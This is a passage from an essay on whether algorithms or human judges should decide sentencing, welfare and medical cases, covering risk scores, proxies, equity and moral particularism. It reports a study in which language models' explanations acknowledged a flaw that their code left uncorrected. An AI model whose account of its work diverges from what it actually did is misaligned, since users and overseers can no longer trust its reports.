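The long record of formulas outperforming human judgement shows that they are hard to beat at repeated predictions with a few possible outcomes, where only the average result counts. It does not show that they understand people better. Much of the work of courts and hospitals involves predictions of this kind, but choosing what to predict and deciding how to act on the result are different tasks.

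Recent comparisons have been less one-sided. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, published in December 2024, tested whether therapists or a machine-learning model could better predict which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right for 67% of patients and the therapists for 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting that every patient would stop would have been right for 49%. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it, and the study found no sign that therapists became more accurate as they saw more patients.

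A formula that matches an expert may still predict poorly. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis from September 2025, found that such algorithms gave a low-risk classification to more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide. The algorithms were no better than older risk scales, and most of the studies it reviewed had a high or unclear risk of bias.

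### Sunstein's argument for government by algorithm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the authors of *Noise*, uses this evidence to argue for algorithms in public administration. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, makes the case at length, and Sunstein, in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, a later interview, adds a test for when an agency should adopt one. The argument can be set out in premises:

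1. Different officials decide the same case differently, and the same official may decide it differently on another day.
2. This variation treats people unequally and produces errors.
3. An algorithm gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, so it has no noise.
4. In some areas of government, an algorithm would also reduce the combined cost of making mistakes and of making decisions.
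5. In those areas, agencies should consider using an algorithm, either to advise officials or to decide.

The asylum figures and the sentencing audit support the first premise well. The third premise is true of a fixed program with fixed inputs, but a whole system can still be noisy. Two courts could buy programs that disagree as much as two judges do, and two clerks could record the same person's history differently, as the gaps in Virginia's files show. Removing all the noise would require everyone to use the same program and fill in the form the same way.

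Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination, either because its inputs reflect discrimination or because the outcome it predicts does. He still thinks a well-built algorithm can do better than officials. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) makes the same argument about bail, where an algorithm outperformed judges who misjudged the highest-risk defendants.

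The test also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In Sunstein's example, a benefits program may be acceptable if it pays a million deserving people and three undeserving ones, but not if it pays ten deserving people and a million undeserving ones. Most real choices are harder, and low noise doesn't help us weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

### When a departure is not noise

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas disputes the suggestion by Sunstein and his co-authors that letting officials depart from rules is inherently noisy. In his view, that depends on whether there are objective reasons to depart in some cases and whether officials reliably respond to them. A judge who exercises equity is, on this view, following a reason the rule leaves out. Leniency does not always require departing from the rules, since sentencing guidelines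 like England's already treat remorse as a mitigating factor.

The definition of noise supports him, because it covers only judgements of the same case, and Ruth's case is different from Joan's. If every judge in Virginia would spare Ruth and imprison Joan, discretion would produce no noise. An audit would record noise only if some judges spared Ruth and others did not, and even then the judges who spared her might be right.

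But this is little help to a defendant who does not know which judge will hear the case. If A responds to good reasons and B does not, half of the defendants still go before B. An institution that wants to keep its officials' discretion therefore has to show that they do respond to good reasons, not just that they could. In the 1981 audit all the judges read the same facts, so better information about the offender cannot explain why they disagreed. Some judges may have been better at seeing what mattered, but their disagreement also varied with region and political ideology, which are not part of any offender's case.

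How an institution could show this depends on the reason for the departure. When an official departs from a recommendation because of a prediction, Meehl's check applies. A court can count how many people reoffended after judges released them against advice, and compare them with similar people whom other judges detained. But no later event can confirm that Ruth deserved leniency, so the court can instead ask the judge to write down the feature that justified it, then give the same file to other judges with that feature pointed out. If they mostly agree, the first judge probably noticed something real. If they remain divided, the feature does not settle the matter for competent judges, and the court may need a rule about it.

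The same burden falls on anyone who wants to replace the judges with a program, and repeatability alone does not meet it.

### One system used everywhere

Tasioulas notes, and Sunstein himself admits, that an algorithm may be "noiselessly yet persistently wrong". Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), explain why this matters more when many institutions use the same system. They argue that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason has made a mistake, but the applicant can go elsewhere. If every employer uses the same system, the same silly reason counts against the applicant everywhere and can shut that person out of a whole field of work.

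Suppose 1,000 suitable applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, about 650 applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost certainly none is wrongly rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use one system, the same 100 applicants are rejected every time and the other 900 are never rejected. Both cases produce about 1,000 wrongful rejections, so the average error rate does not show how many of them fall on the same person.

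A defender of uniformity can point out that fewer people suffer any wrongful rejection under the shared system, and that a shared mistake is easier to find and correct. Human employers' mistakes are not independent either, because some prejudices are common. But being rejected by all ten employers is usually much more than ten times as bad as being rejected by one, because an applicant rejected by only nine still has a job. Employers could spread the mistakes across more applicants by using different systems or by choosing randomly between borderline applicants, though both would bring back some of the variation that a uniform system removes.

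The objection has less force when a person faces only one decision, as a defendant like Ruth does at sentencing. It has more force if she appeals and the appeal court relies on the same score, because the second decision will then repeat any mistake in the first. An asylum applicant who drew the strictest judge in Miami could at least hope that somebody else would see the claim differently on appeal.

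## What an optimised decision leaves out

A policy can produce the best average result available and still be wrong for a particular person, even if only one court uses it. The model may lack a decisive fact about that person. The objective may be a measurable proxy for what matters, or it may omit a moral reason that does not concern outcomes, such as desert or a promise. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others.

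### Missing facts, poor proxies and missing reasons

In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Somebody who sees that he has just broken a leg will expect him to stay at home this week, but the prediction from past Fridays alone is still 90%. Psychologists call such exceptions broken-leg cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which concerns algorithms that assist university advisers, describes one based on a real student. The student had a medical condition that ruled out long walks, and the algorithm had no access to that information. The adviser found a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student earned high grades that semester.

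A widely used healthcare algorithm predicted medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Zhang and Coston (2026) explain in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that its cost predictions seemed accurate across races, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. More facts about each patient would not have fixed this, because the algorithm would still have predicted spending. Virginia's form also depends on a proxy, because the Commission counted arrests that led to a felony conviction. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that nobody can observe all criminal activity, so a tool meant to predict crime has to predict something else.

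Past decisions can distort a proxy too. Suppose a child-welfare agency has received 100 reports about families with identical records. It investigated and helped 80 of the families, and a child later came to harm in 8 of them. It took no action on the other 20, and a child came to harm in 8 of those. The recorded rate of harm is 16%. But an agency deciding whether to ignore a new report needs the rate among families who received no help, which is 40%. A model trained on all 100 reports would underestimate that risk because its data would include families whom help had protected.

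An optimised decision can also leave out a moral reason. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. Suppose a prosecutor privately promised Joan a community sentence in return for evidence against the man who buys stolen bicycles, and she gave it. The promise has no effect on Joan's risk of reoffending, so a program that only minimises future crime would give the promise no weight. Desert also concerns the past. How much Ruth is to blame depends on what she did and what she was facing at the time, whatever a sentence might achieve.

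### The reply that the objective can be extended

Defenders of optimisation reply that designers can add any fact that matters to the record, replace a wrong target with a better one, and assign a loss to breaking a promise or punishing someone undeservedly. The decision that looked like an exception then becomes the optimum. On this view, nobody should ask for Ruth to be spared without explaining why, and any such explanation describes a better objective. Hare's thesis of universalisability supports the reply, because a reason for sparing Ruth must be a feature that other people could share, and such a feature could in principle be recorded on a form.

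There is also a mathematical result behind it. Let *a* be a decision, *x* the existing record and *z* an extra fact. Then

E[ min*ₐ* E(*L*(*a*, *y*) | *x*, *z*) | *x* ] ≤ min*ₐ* E(*L*(*a*, *y*) | *x*).

The left side is the average loss if the decider can choose after learning *z*, and the right side is the average loss if everyone with record *x* must receive the same decision. The left side is never larger, because a decider who learns *z* can ignore it.

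In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 people with a score of 38 would reoffend. With a penalty of 1 for each needless imprisonment and 2 for each released person who reoffends, imprisoning everyone was optimal and gave a total penalty of 60. Now imagine that 50 of them have a relative willing to house them, and that only 10 of these 50 would reoffend, compared with 30 of the others. Releasing the 50 with a relative and imprisoning the other 50 gives a penalty of 20 for each group, or 40 in total. Release is now optimal for half the people whom the old policy imprisoned.

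The result assumes that the system knows the true rates. A real system has to estimate them, and extra entries may add little. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Renée Jorgensen (2021) notes that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in many US courts, uses up to 137 features and is correct about 68% of the time, while a simple formula with seven features does about as well.

### Facts too rare to count or too easy to fake

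The reply works well for facts that are common, recorded and hard to fake, but less well for rare ones. A circumstance that affects one offender in a thousand would have appeared about once among the 996 people in Virginia's study, so its observed reoffending rate would have been either 0% or 100%. Combinations of facts make this worse, since twenty yes-or-no entries allow more than a million different records. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes several ways exceptions arise. A larger sample helps with rare facts, and a more flexible model helps with complicated patterns, but neither helps with a fact that nobody recorded.

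Glotz's friends don't need a table of data on broken legs, because they know what a broken leg does. A program might use the same kind of knowledge. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, so a fact no longer has to fit a box on a form. This makes the optimiser's case considerably stronger, though someone must still have written the fact down. It also changes what the optimiser is defending, because a system that responds to features nobody listed in advance is using something close to contextual judgement. Its repeatability no longer comes from a short list of entries that anyone can check.

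Researchers can also apply Meehl's check on experts to the cases that experts call exceptions. These cases may have nothing else in common, but researchers can still count them as a group. Court records give some evidence on whether people's overrides improve predictions.

Some facts become weaker evidence once people know that a decision depends on them. Suppose that 50 of 100 offenders are sorry, and that 40 of those 50 write to the victim unprompted, as do 5 of the others. A letter is then good evidence of remorse, since 40 of the 45 letters are sincere. If the court announces that a letter takes ten points off an offender's score, all 100 offenders will write one, and only half the letters will be sincere. Jorgensen argues that this kind of gaming is a problem when the proxy is only loosely connected to the target and people can easily alter the proxy without changing the target. Studying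 for a law school admissions test is less of a problem, because it also improves the reasoning that the schools want.

An apology letter meets all four of Jorgensen's conditions, but caring for a disabled father does not, because it takes years and other people can confirm it. An optimiser could therefore reasonably add an entry for it. Keeping the remorse entry secret would prevent gaming, but Jorgensen argues that criminal law can rarely justify secret predictors, since people must be able to know what will count against them. Judges also receive insincere letters and may be bad at spotting them, but they can at least ask the offender an unexpected question.

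### Replacing a proxy

A better target sometimes exists. A hospital can measure illness instead of spending, and the child-welfare agency can train its model only on families it left alone, which gives the right figure of 40%. According to Zhang and Coston, the second repair requires that, among families with the same recorded features, the agency's past choice to investigate was unrelated to the harm that would have followed without help. If call workers investigated the families who sounded worst by phone, the 20 they left alone were safer than the rest, and 40% is too low for the whole group. Repairing the proxy well may therefore depend on facts that only the call workers had.

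Somebody also has to notice the fault. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write prediction programs for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the request contained no hint, the six earlier models never corrected for past decisions in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, and the five newer ones did so in 23% and 2% of their answers respectively. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers to these requests, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not correct it. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the programs were right, and for the newer models a simple description of how decisions affect outcomes was nearly always enough. Ordinary testing would not expose a missing correction. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that the usual measures of accuracy compare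 predictions with the proxy, so a model can score well and still be invalid for its real purpose.

Even a small remaining mismatch between a system's objective and people's values can matter if the system searches hard enough for the highest score. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine a program that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. The program's objective matches theirs on three settings but gives the collision 1.0, making it the highest-scoring option. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, an objective of this kind can pass any test that tolerates a mistake about even one outcome. The proof shows that such objectives exist, not that anyone is likely to build one, and sentencing forms are used to choose among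 far less extreme options. Still, it means that agreement in most cases is weak evidence that the highest-scoring option is a good one.

### Putting a price on a moral reason

An optimiser can also count breaking a promise as a loss. If breaking the promise to Joan carries a penalty of 5, the program will keep it unless keeping it adds more than 5 to its other losses. Philosophers call this consequentialising. It captures something true, because most people think a serious enough emergency justifies breaking a promise.

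But a penalty of this kind leads the program to minimise the number of broken promises. It would break its promise to Joan if that stopped two other prosecutors from breaking theirs, and Joan could fairly object that the sentence was owed to her. There is also a problem with penalising the punishment of innocent people. If the penalty is finite, enough small benefits to others will justify punishing an innocent person. If it is infinite, the program can never convict anyone, because every conviction carries some chance of error.

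A designer can avoid both results by forbidding certain acts, such as punishing a person the court knows is innocent, before the optimisation begins. Dwork and colleagues treat their fairness condition this way. The solution works, but much of the objection still holds, because the designer has decided on other grounds what the system may not trade away. If two prohibitions conflict, someone will again have to decide what to do.

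A single objective also requires its values to share a scale. A judge might compare a community sentence, *A*, which lets Ruth look after her father, with a short jail term, *B*, which does more to address the owner's grievance, and think neither is better. A function *u* that scores both must then set *u*(*A*) = *u*(*B*). If the community sentence were an hour shorter, and this were a slight improvement, its score would rise above *u*(*A*), and therefore above *u*(*B*), so the function would rank it above jail. If the judge reasonably denies that one hour makes the community sentence better than jail, no function of this kind represents the judge's view, whatever factors it includes.

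A defender of optimisation may answer that the judge was unsure which sentence was better, and this is hard to rule out. They may also answer that the judge must choose, and that the choice shows how the judge trades one consideration against another. But it shows only what this judge did, and a different choice might not have been a mistake. Computer scientists disagree about a related question. Cross and colleagues cite a 2021 claim that maximising one reward function can fully describe human preferences, and two 2023 papers that challenge it under particular formal assumptions.

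### Rule worship and the two levels

Utilitarians hold that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most well-being. Because they agree on this objective, their disagreement about rules is a good test case for whether to follow a policy when departing from it would do more good.

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), imagined being on a desert island with a dying friend and promising to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After being rescued, Smart would give the money to a hospital, which could do more good with it. Nobody else knew of the promise, so breaking it would not weaken anyone's trust. Smart accepted that rules are useful when time is short or when self-interest might distort a calculation. But he thought that obeying a rule while knowing that breaking it would do more good was superstitious "rule-worship".

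For Smart, a system that must follow its policy in every case is acceptable only while nobody involved knows better. A clerk who sees the broken leg and still enters 90% is worshipping a rule. A clerk who follows the table despite feeling sure that a case is special is not, if such feelings are less reliable than the table. Smart's view also does not help Joan, because it gives a secret promise to her no more independent weight than the promise on the island.

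In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished rules that summarise experience from rules that define a practice. Anyone may set aside a summary when a case is unusual. But a baseball batter who has had three strikes cannot ask for a fourth on the grounds that it would be best on the whole, because the rules define what it is to bat. Rawls thought promising and punishment were practices in this sense. A utilitarian may argue about whether to have the practice of promising and what excuses it should allow, but someone who has made a promise may not decide case by case whether keeping it is best. Rawls also imagined an institution called "telishment", in which officials may condemn an innocent person whenever they think society would benefit, and noted that nobody could then tell whether a convicted person was guilty.

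On Rawls's account, a program that sentences people should not consult general well-being in each case. It should apply the rules of the practice, including their built-in exceptions, and leave general well-being to whoever designs the rules. Virginia's 31-point threshold only summarises evidence about risk, so a judge may depart from it. But the rule that courts punish only the guilty is part of the practice, and neither a judge nor a program may set it aside because of a forecast. A follower of Smart can still ask why a practice should always be followed, even when the stakes are high. Rawls explains why someone who steps outside the practice of promising cannot claim to be keeping a promise, but not why keeping it always matters more than what is at stake.

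In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing two levels of thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned not to break lightly. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles, resolve conflicts between them and decide unusual cases. An archangel with complete information and no bias would need only critical thinking. Ordinary people should usually keep to good principles, because those who think a case is an exception are often mistaken or making excuses.

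A system with one fixed policy works only at the intuitive level, so on Hare's theory somebody outside the system must revise the policy and handle the cases it does not fit. A system that works out the best outcome in each case would need something like the archangel's knowledge. The weak point in Hare's scheme is the move between levels, because the person who decides that a case is unusual has the same biases that the principles were meant to control.

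### The right to be treated as an individual

People who object to a score often complain that it does not treat them as individuals, sometimes even when the score is accurate. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) examines a definition by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, on which one person treats another as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not, informs the treatment. A judge who imprisons Ruth on the basis of five entries without reading a report about her father fails this test, but a program that used the report could pass it.

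Beeghly objects that the definition excuses some people too easily. A man raised in a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and assumes they are degenerates may have no reasonable access to better information, yet he still wrongs them. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, endorse Benjamin Eidelson's objection that the definition reduces a particular way of wronging someone to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence.

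Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) explains the requirement in its title as respect for autonomy. Beeghly sets out two conditions for meeting it. A decider must give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how the person has shaped her own life, and must not judge her choices in a way that disparages her ability to make them. Ruth's repentance and her care for her father are evidence of that kind, so a decision based on the form alone would not meet the first condition. The second condition still allows a forecast that Ruth will probably reoffend, as long as nobody treats it as settling what she will choose. Munch and Knudsen reply that wrongly locking people up violates their autonomy but does not necessarily overlook their individuality. They think deciders should recognise each person as an agent with her own beliefs, desires and intentions.

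Jorgensen interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law, not as protection for a separate interest. On this view, other people's crimes are not a reason to impose extra burdens on someone who resembles them. She therefore holds that people must be able to control any predictor used in criminal law and must know that it counts, and that any burden they cannot avoid must bring larger benefits to the people who bear it.

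Most of Ruth's score fails the first condition. Her age and the entry for her sex and offence supply 29 of her 38 points. The Commission could answer that the form only offers leniency and never adds to a sentence. Jorgensen accepts that such schemes may be an improvement, but warns that they benefit people without the markers of disadvantage and reduce political support for the rest.

Sabera (2025) argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that Jorgensen concedes too much. Some factors that seem to be under a person's control, such as having friends with arrest records, depend heavily on where the person grew up. More fundamentally, Sabera holds that punishment must never exceed what someone deserves for past acts, so no forecast can justify extra punishment, however fairly the state chooses its predictors. This view protects people from extra punishment more strongly than Jorgensen's does, but it doesn't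 settle who should receive leniency.

### Does all judgement generalise?

The standard objection to any such right is that nobody can judge a person without generalising from others. Beeghly discusses versions of this objection by Frederick Schauer, Richard Arneson and Michael Levin, and *Differences that make a difference* likewise describes profiling as a universal feature of human thought. In one of Beeghly's examples, a lost five-year-old in a grocery store does nothing wrong by expecting help from an adult in uniform, even though the child is judging the adult by group membership.

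This defeats the claim that generalising is wrong in itself. Lippert-Rasmussen, Eidelson and Jorgensen all accept that it isn't, and their accounts limit how deciders may use generalisations. Jorgensen also suggests that justifying harm to someone requires resilient confidence, which few new facts would overturn. A sixth fact may sharply change an estimate based on five entries on a form. A judge's hunch may be just as fragile, so this requirement counts against hasty judges as well as short forms.

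Another reply is that some judgements are not forecasts. A court uses general knowledge to decide whether Ruth took the bicycle and what pressure she was under, while a risk score uses other people's behaviour to predict her future behaviour. Both involve generalisation, but only the court's conclusion can establish what she deserves, because it concerns what she did.

In *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Schultz (2026) draws on Rawls's later work on justice to argue that treating people as predictable is incompatible with treating them as free. This seems too strong, because it would also condemn a judge who predicts that a defendant will flee, and friends predict each other's behaviour without disrespect. Schultz is more convincing when he says that an official's presence is only a performance if the score is the only reason the official can give for a decision.

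Cen and Raghavan turn the complaint into a duty on the decider. Before applying a data-driven rule, the decider must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and more care when the possible harm is greater. The person does not have to prove that the rule made a mistake. They cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender. The duty leaves open how much checking is enough, and a lender deciding on a small loan could do very little. A court about to imprison Ruth would have to look beyond her 38 points, though it might still send her to prison.

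## Judging the particular case: particularism, rules and equity

A court that looks beyond Ruth's 38 points still has to decide what to do with the facts it finds. Aristotle thought a court should correct the rule as the rule's maker would have. Some modern philosophers go further and argue that good moral judgement does not depend on rules at all. If they are right, a program that only applies rules will judge some cases badly, however many rules it has. But a program that has learned from thousands of past cases may not be applying rules in the sense these philosophers mean.

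### Aristotle on correcting the law

People praise equitable conduct even when it departs from the law. Aristotle found this puzzling, because if the law is just, a departure from it ought to be unjust. He answers, in the chapter *Of equity* in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that equity is a kind of justice. It is better than legal justice where the law goes wrong, but not better than justice itself.

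Aristotle argues that the law goes wrong because it must be general, and on some matters no general statement is always correct. Lawmakers choose what is right in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some. He blames neither them nor the law, since the difficulty comes from the variety of human action. When an exception arises, the judge should fill the gap by deciding as the lawmaker would if present. Aristotle compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

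In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle gives the example of a law against wounding people with iron. The law cannot list every size and shape of weapon, so a man who hits somebody while wearing an iron ring is guilty under its wording. An equitable judge would not treat the ring as a weapon.

Equity is also a trait of character. An equitable person does not insist on legal rights when doing so would harm others, and will take less than the law allows. Suppose a lease lets a landlord charge an extra month's rent for any late payment, and a tenant pays a day late after a night in hospital. An equitable landlord would waive the charge, because its purpose is to deter carelessness and this tenant was not careless.

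Equity, unlike mercy, does not depend on compassion, so the landlord need not feel sorry for the tenant. *Dilemmas of Discretion* (2022), a chapter on the rule of law, describes equity as working within the law's aims, and mercy as compassionate grace that tempers justice. Virginia's form is meant to find offenders who could safely stay out of prison. If something about Ruth makes her safer than her score suggests, a judge who spares her prison for that reason is applying equity, because the decision serves the form's purpose. If the judge accepts the score and thinks she deserves prison, but spares her out of compassion, that is mercy.

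Aristotle's method works best for cases the lawmaker did not foresee. The Virginia commission must have known that its age bands would leave some 29-year-olds just above the threshold. A judge who ignores Ruth's birthday is therefore overruling the commission rather than filling a gap it left.

### Kant's objection to courts of equity

Immanuel Kant agreed that equity can give a person a genuine claim, but he denied that a court could enforce it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he imagines a servant who agrees to work for a year for a fixed sum. By the end of the year the currency has lost value, and the wages buy much less than they would have when the contract was made. The servant can appeal to equity, but the contract does not mention depreciation, so the judge has no definite terms for working out what the employer owes. Kant concluded that a court of equity is a contradiction,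 and he left such claims to conscience. He allowed judges to follow equity only where their own rights were at stake.

A modern court could calculate the servant's loss from a price index, so the example shows only that courts sometimes lack a measure. When they do, Kant's worry is serious. In the seventeenth century the English jurist John Selden complained that equity varied with each Lord Chancellor's conscience, as if the length of a foot depended on the Chancellor's own foot. The Chancellor's court later developed settled doctrines, which made equity more predictable and more like ordinary law. *Dilemmas of Discretion* holds that institutions can give equity a public framework. England's theft guideline does something similar with its open-ended list of reasons for a lighter sentence.

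### Dancy on reasons that change sides

Aristotle's judge starts from a rule and corrects it, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral thinking needs rules even as a starting point. In *Moral Particularism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defends the view of that name, which holds that moral judgement can be rational without relying on moral principles, even if some of them are true.

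A principle might hold that every broken promise is wrong, whatever else is true of it. Dancy thinks that principles as strict as this leave no room for real moral conflict, because if two of them clash, one must be false. A weaker principle holds only that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other considerations may count for more. The philosopher W. D. Ross defended a list of such principles in 1930, and they are Dancy's main target. His argument runs roughly as follows:

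1. A feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another case, or a reason against it. Dancy calls this the holism of reasons.
2. Holism is true of reasons for belief and of ordinary reasons for action.
3. Nobody has given a good explanation of why moral reasons should work differently.
4. Moral reasons can therefore be expected to change sides too, and moral thought does not depend on features that always count the same way.

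If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, rather than a weak reason to believe it is red that the drug outweighs. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason for it if the aim is to protest against the law. Dancy's moral examples include wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow, which is considerate but no better for being so. In sentencing, caring for an elderly father usually favours leniency, but it may count against an offender who used his or her position as carer to steal from him.

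Dancy also distinguishes reasons from the conditions that allow them to be reasons. If you made a promise freely, your reason to keep it is that you promised. The absence of coercion is an enabling condition rather than a second reason. Without it, the promise would not have been a reason.

Some philosophers have questioned the step from ordinary reasons to moral ones. Brad Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad*, argues that particularism about action is too surprising for an analogy with belief to establish. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. Illegality, for instance, seems to matter because of other things, such as fairness or social order, and those may always count the same way. Crisp also offers the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act, and it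 is hard to see how this could vary from case to case.

Generalists, who think moral judgement depends on principles, can accept holism and still write principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holism leaves open whether there is a regular pattern in when a consideration counts for or against an act. A default principle might hold that a promise is a reason to act unless it came from coercion or fraud, or was a promise to do something immoral. Richard Holton suggests adding a "that's it" clause, so that an act is wrong if it is a lie and no other principle supersedes the ban on lying. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which exclude games where deception is part of the fun. These principles explain most of Dancy's cases as well as particularism does.

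Dancy replies that a principle with every exception built in guarantees that it contains a reason but no longer states one, and he sees no need for the guarantee. This is a fair point about what a reason is, but a court may want the guarantee anyway. His examples show that no short list of features with fixed effects is enough. They do not show that the exceptions would never run out, and it is hard to see how examples alone could.

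### McDowell on what a code cannot capture

John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody could write down a reasonably adult moral outlook as a set of rules. However subtle the rules, a case would eventually arise in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong to the person who wrote them. That person need not have changed their mind, because the rules never captured the whole outlook.

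McDowell argues that people can judge consistently without following a principle, even an unstated one. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has been adding 2 correctly reaches 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008 and so on. Everything the pupil wrote earlier fits both the rule the teacher meant and a different one, so no finite stretch of behaviour proves that a particular rule was guiding it. We still rightly expect people to write 1002. McDowell thinks this confidence rests on a shared human nature and way of life, including a shared sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on that, then depending on it is not a defect in moral judgement either.

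On this view, a virtuous person knows what to do by seeing which fact matters. Suppose somebody must choose between going to a pleasant party and comforting a friend in trouble. McDowell denies that a general ranking of concerns, fixed in advance, could settle every such choice. The virtuous person sees the friend's trouble as the important fact and, for the moment, has no reason to go to the party. Seeing this may take effort, and argument can help, although it will not compel agreement as a proof does.

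The Stanford Encyclopedia survey notes that a fluent speaker may see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar follows rules, so judging by perception doesn't show that there are no rules. The argument from Wittgenstein may also prove too much. If it applies to adding 2, it applies to every concept, and so counts no more against moral principles than against the rules of logic. Neither objection refutes McDowell's more modest claim that a person can judge rationally and consistently without having a code to apply.

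### Hooker's two farmers

Even if particularists are right about reasons, depending on a particularist might be risky. Hooker imagines two farmers, Patty and Gerry, who each ask for your help with this week's harvest and promise to help with yours next month. If the one you choose breaks the promise, you will go bankrupt. You cannot sue, reputation will not influence them, and all you know about either is their moral beliefs.

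Gerry is a generalist in Ross's style. He thinks breaking a promise always counts against an act, unless the promise is coerced, fraudulent or immoral. He would break his promise if a relative's life were in danger. You cannot be sure how great the danger would have to be, but you know roughly what would change his mind. Patty is a particularist. She thinks any fact might deprive a promise of its force, and she cannot tell you in advance which facts would. Hooker concludes you should choose Gerry.

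The argument does not assume that Patty has worse judgement. Somebody who never broke a promise would be even more dependable than Gerry, but Hooker thinks such strictness is mistaken. He claims only that if two moral theories are otherwise equally plausible, we have more reason to accept the one whose followers strangers could trust.

Dancy answers that people who judge case by case can still be predictable. Hooker agrees that some of his particularist friends are entirely reliable, though he suspects that they do not really live by their theory. He can rely on what he knows of his friends' past conduct, but most defendants do not know their judge. Generalists also lose some of the predictability that Hooker values if their principles have many exceptions and leave room for judgement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia survey points out.

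### Written rulebooks and trained models

Virginia's form is a code that anyone can apply mechanically. Holists can easily object to it, because each entry adds the same number of points whatever the others contain. The commission did allow for one interaction by combining sex and type of offence in a single entry.

Suppose a form gave offenders two points towards leniency for looking after a parent. If the parent was the victim, the care should instead count one point against them, because it made the theft a breach of trust. No fixed number can do both, but a simple formula can:

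*points towards leniency* = 2*c* − 3*cs*.

Here *c* is 1 if the offender looks after a parent and 0 otherwise, and *s* is 1 if the parent was the victim and 0 otherwise. Looking after the parent adds 2 points when *s* is 0 and subtracts 1 when *s* is 1. Holism is therefore a good objection to adding up a fixed number of points for each factor, but it does not rule out computer programs, or even rulebooks with enough exceptions.

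Someone writing a rulebook must think of each interaction between features, which is difficult because even twenty yes-or-no features make 190 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. A model trained on many cases can pick up interactions that nobody wrote down. Aristotle's complaint about general language and McDowell's about codes both concern what people can state in advance, so they apply directly to a rulebook, but they do not show that a trained model must get the exceptions wrong.

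The model could also be considered a code, because its internal settings fix an output for every input. Particularists already accept that something like this exists. They agree with most generalists that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so in principle a table could match every possible description of a case with the right verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia survey, both sides generally deny that such a table would consist of moral principles, since it would be full of irrelevant details and explain nothing. A trained model at best approximates part of the table, and a particularist can consistently accept that the model might often be right.

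Other arguments do apply to trained models. A model could agree with good judges about every past case and then diverge from them on a new one, like Wittgenstein's pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. We expect human pupils not to do this because they share a background with us. A model trained on human writing may have absorbed some of that background, and researchers can test how much by asking it when to grant exceptions. A model trained on the decisions of officials who applied a rule rigidly will probably apply it rigidly too, because those decisions contain little evidence of what the lawmaker would have wanted in an unusual case.

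McDowell would add that a virtuous person is moved by the friend's trouble, while a program could recommend the right visit without caring about anyone. This difference matters much more for whether we should call the program virtuous than for whether we should follow its advice.

Hooker's objection is more of a problem for the trained model than for the form. Anyone can find out which facts change the form's result, but with the trained model, as with Patty, almost any detail might be decisive. Unlike with Patty, people can test the model on thousands of invented cases before relying on it. Asking the model to explain its decisions is a weaker safeguard because, as Bonicalzi warns, efforts to make such systems understandable may produce intuitive but false explanations.

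### A speed limit and a ban on unreasonable speed

Lawmakers faced a similar choice, between rules and standards, long before computers. A rule specifies in advance which facts decide the outcome, while a standard sets a goal and leaves the decider to apply it. To keep a street safe, a town could impose a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or ban unreasonable speed.

| Driver | 30 mph limit | Ban on unreasonable speed |
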